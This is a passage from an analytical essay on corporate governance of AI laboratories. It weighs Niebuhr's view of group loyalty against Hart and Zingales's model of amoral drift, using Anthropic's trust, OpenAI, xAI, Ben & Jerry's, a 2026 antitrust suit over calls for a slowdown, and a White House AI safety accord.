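### Incentives or self-deception

The stockholders in Hart and Zingales's example know the buyer will cause harm, but they sell because refusing would achieve nothing. Niebuhr's group members usually see less clearly what they are doing. They come to believe that what benefits the group is right, and their loyalty makes this belief harder to question.

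The economists' account is better than Niebuhr's at predicting when a mission will fail. In their example, the buyer can outbid the existing owners only because dropping the mission adds $50 to profit. If it added $5, the buyer would have little to gain. A mission should therefore last while it costs little profit and come under pressure as that cost rises. This fits Ben & Jerry's, whose campaigning suited its owner for about twenty years, and OpenAI's cap, which investors accepted while they seemed unlikely to reach it. Niebuhr would have expected both missions to come under pressure eventually, but his theory gives no way to predict when.

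Amoral drift also implies that changing people's voting power and pay should change what a company does. Niebuhr gives reasons to expect less from such reforms. A foundation that nobody owns can still want to be larger and more important, and founders whom no investor can dismiss can still want to win. His theory also predicts that people will describe a retreat from the mission as a better way to serve it. Anthropic did this when it dropped its general promise to pause, and so did OpenAI's employees when they accused the directors of not caring about the mission. But a sound argument for changing course would look the same from outside, so Niebuhr's theory can make a reader suspicious of such arguments but can't show that any one of them is wrong.

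A laboratory that paid its staff entirely in cash would help separate the two explanations. If its employees still backed a popular chief executive against a board worried about safety, equity could not be the main reason, and Niebuhr's emphasis on loyalty would look right. If they accepted the board's decision, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter would have the better explanation. Loyalty and equity may also reinforce each other, since people find it easier to believe in a cause when they profit from it.

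### Companies are easier to redesign than nations

Niebuhr was thinking mainly of groups that no legislature can redesign. A company exists only because the law allows it to, and a legislature can change what duties its directors owe, who may sue them and whether its owner may sell it. Denmark's law on foundations does much of this already. Niebuhr's pessimism about groups should therefore apply less strongly to companies.

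This is a good objection, and the table partly supports it. The two strongest checks, the attorneys general and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, both depend on public law. But that is close to what Niebuhr recommended, since the state is a power outside the company. The objection is much weaker when founders and investors write the rules themselves. They can usually change those rules too, as xAI's owners did. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would always uphold a charter its founder tried to make permanent if enough later stockholders wanted to change it.

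### A check may work without anyone using it

Defenders of Anthropic's trust could say that the last column of the table is unfair. If executives know that the trustees would object to a reckless plan, they may never propose it, and outsiders will not see the trustees' influence.

Deterrence of this sort does happen. Novo Nordisk's chairman gave way without a vote because he knew he would lose, and OpenAI changed its plan without either attorney general suing. Both cases left a visible trace, though, because the Foundation had stated its demands and OpenAI publicly reversed a plan it had announced.

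The absence of a public dispute is weak evidence that the trust is powerless, and it doesn't support the view that the trust is a real deterrent. Suppose someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and puts the chance of no public dispute by now at 80% if the trust is a real deterrent and 95% if it is powerless. On these invented figures, the absence of a dispute should lower their estimate that the trust is a real deterrent only from 50% to about 46%.

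Before the public offering, Anthropic gave a say over the trust's fourth director to a committee that its founders will probably control. This suggests that the founders took the trust seriously, since people seldom protect themselves from a power they consider empty. The change also weakened the trust. Board minutes showing that executives had dropped a plan because the trustees would oppose it would be better evidence. Anthropic could publish an account of one such case once the details were no longer commercially sensitive.

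### Guardians whom nobody elected

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter object to these structures from the investors' point of view. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry’s. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Fried and Reiter argue that investors in all three companies supply capital without having the final say over how managers weigh commercial aims against social ones. Directors whom investors did not elect can then pursue the mission at investors' expense.

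Investors can largely protect themselves from this risk, because both AI companies disclosed it in advance and investors could pay less for the shares or refuse to buy. The public had no such choice, and Niebuhr would have taken the objection very seriously when made on the public's behalf. A handful of people who choose their own successors may come to decide how one of the world's most powerful technologies develops, and they may be wrong about what humanity needs.

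One way to reduce the danger is to let guardians block decisions without letting them run the company. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but cannot order the company to build a weapon. Anthropic's trust can choose directors who help run the whole business, a broader power that is easier to misuse. A veto can also do harm, since people could die while a useful medical system is delayed, but the guardians can lift it when they learn more.

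Guardians also need somebody who can remove them, but this is hard to arrange because any way of removing them also lets the company get rid of a guardian who is doing the job well. Anthropic left the power to overrule its trust with people inside the company. Denmark uses an outside regulator, which seems better, although it depends on the regulator being competent and honest.

### Founders who kept to their convictions

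Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence that structure alone doesn't explain a company's conduct, because no trustee or stockholder is known to have required it. Ben & Jerry's directors also took a stand that no rule required. In both cases, what mattered most was a choice that a study of votes and contracts alone would miss.

But conviction is hard to rely on. Anthropic's leaders dropped their promise to pause in the same week, and Musk kept xAI's public benefit purpose for little more than a year. Public accounts also overstate how often founders refuse to compromise, because quiet compromises usually don't make the news.

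Structure still affects how long founders can act on their convictions. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept their beliefs after they sold their company, but they lost the power to act on them. Anthropic's founders have kept that power through their special share, and they would still have it if their beliefs changed.

### When rivals do not stop

Each structure in the table governs only one company, so even a perfect structure might achieve little if a competitor went on doing what that company had refused to do.

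Hart and Zingales show that competition does not always make good conduct more expensive. Suppose a company can make 100 units, which cost $8 each if it keeps its mission and $6 each if it doesn't. At a price of $10, it earns $200 with the mission and $400 without, so the mission costs $200. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the company earns $100 without the mission. With the mission, it would lose $1 on every unit, so it would do better to close. The mission now costs only the $100 in profit that the company gives up by closing. Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may care so much about the company's survival that the result changes.

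A single powerful rival creates a different problem. In the earlier example, a stockholder who put enough weight on harm to outsiders would vote to keep the mission because that prevented $60 of harm. If a rival without a mission would take all the business and do the same harm, keeping the mission prevents none of it. Within the model, even someone who cared about strangers as much as himself would then have no reason to accept the loss, so replacing selfish stockholders with altruistic trustees would not help. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway.

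AI laboratories often make this argument, and it is probably true in part. But it assumes that a rival would do all the same harm just as soon. If one of a few leading laboratories paused, its competitors might have less to copy and less reason to hurry, and governments would gain some time. The argument is also convenient for each laboratory, as Niebuhr would have noticed, and because each can make it about the others, it could keep them all racing even if none wanted to.

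### The calls for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement describing intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

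These statements committed the leaders to little, since each offered to slow down only if the others did. They still matter as evidence because the heads of companies with very different structures all described a problem that none of those structures could solve.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly harm customers, much as rivals who agree on prices do. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

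The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, had reason to warn against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. An agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newcomers or let them charge more for older models. Niebuhr would have wanted someone outside the industry to supervise such a deal.

The suit may also be weak on its facts. Public statements of support on the same day fall short of a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something. No ruling is known. But even an unsuccessful suit could make the companies' lawyers less willing to let them discuss a joint pause. Each company could then lawfully stop alone, but would lose a lot of ground to its competitors, while the legality of stopping together would be in doubt. Amodei anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the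 government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them.

### What the White House Accord requires

The government has so far brokered a voluntary agreement with no commitment to slow down. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what the administration calls an accord on "super intelligence", its name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the accord is morally binding and leaves room for Congress to turn it into law.

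Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under the terms, as Basu (2026) summed them up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the companies are to press ahead and police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*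 quotes the White House as saying that by the same date each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. As of early December, none of these deadlines had passed and the commitments remained voluntary.

The accord's main advantage over a charter or a trust is that it covers several rivals at once. A company that spends money on an audit is less likely to fall behind if its competitors do the same. Outside auditors could also give boards information that doesn't come from the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors badly needed in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees that could use this information.

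But each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but securities law requires listed companies to have those audits, and a public regulator inspects the audit firms. The accord has no comparable legal requirement or inspections. The published commitments do not let an auditor stop a release, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the audits. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, nor has any Chinese laboratory.
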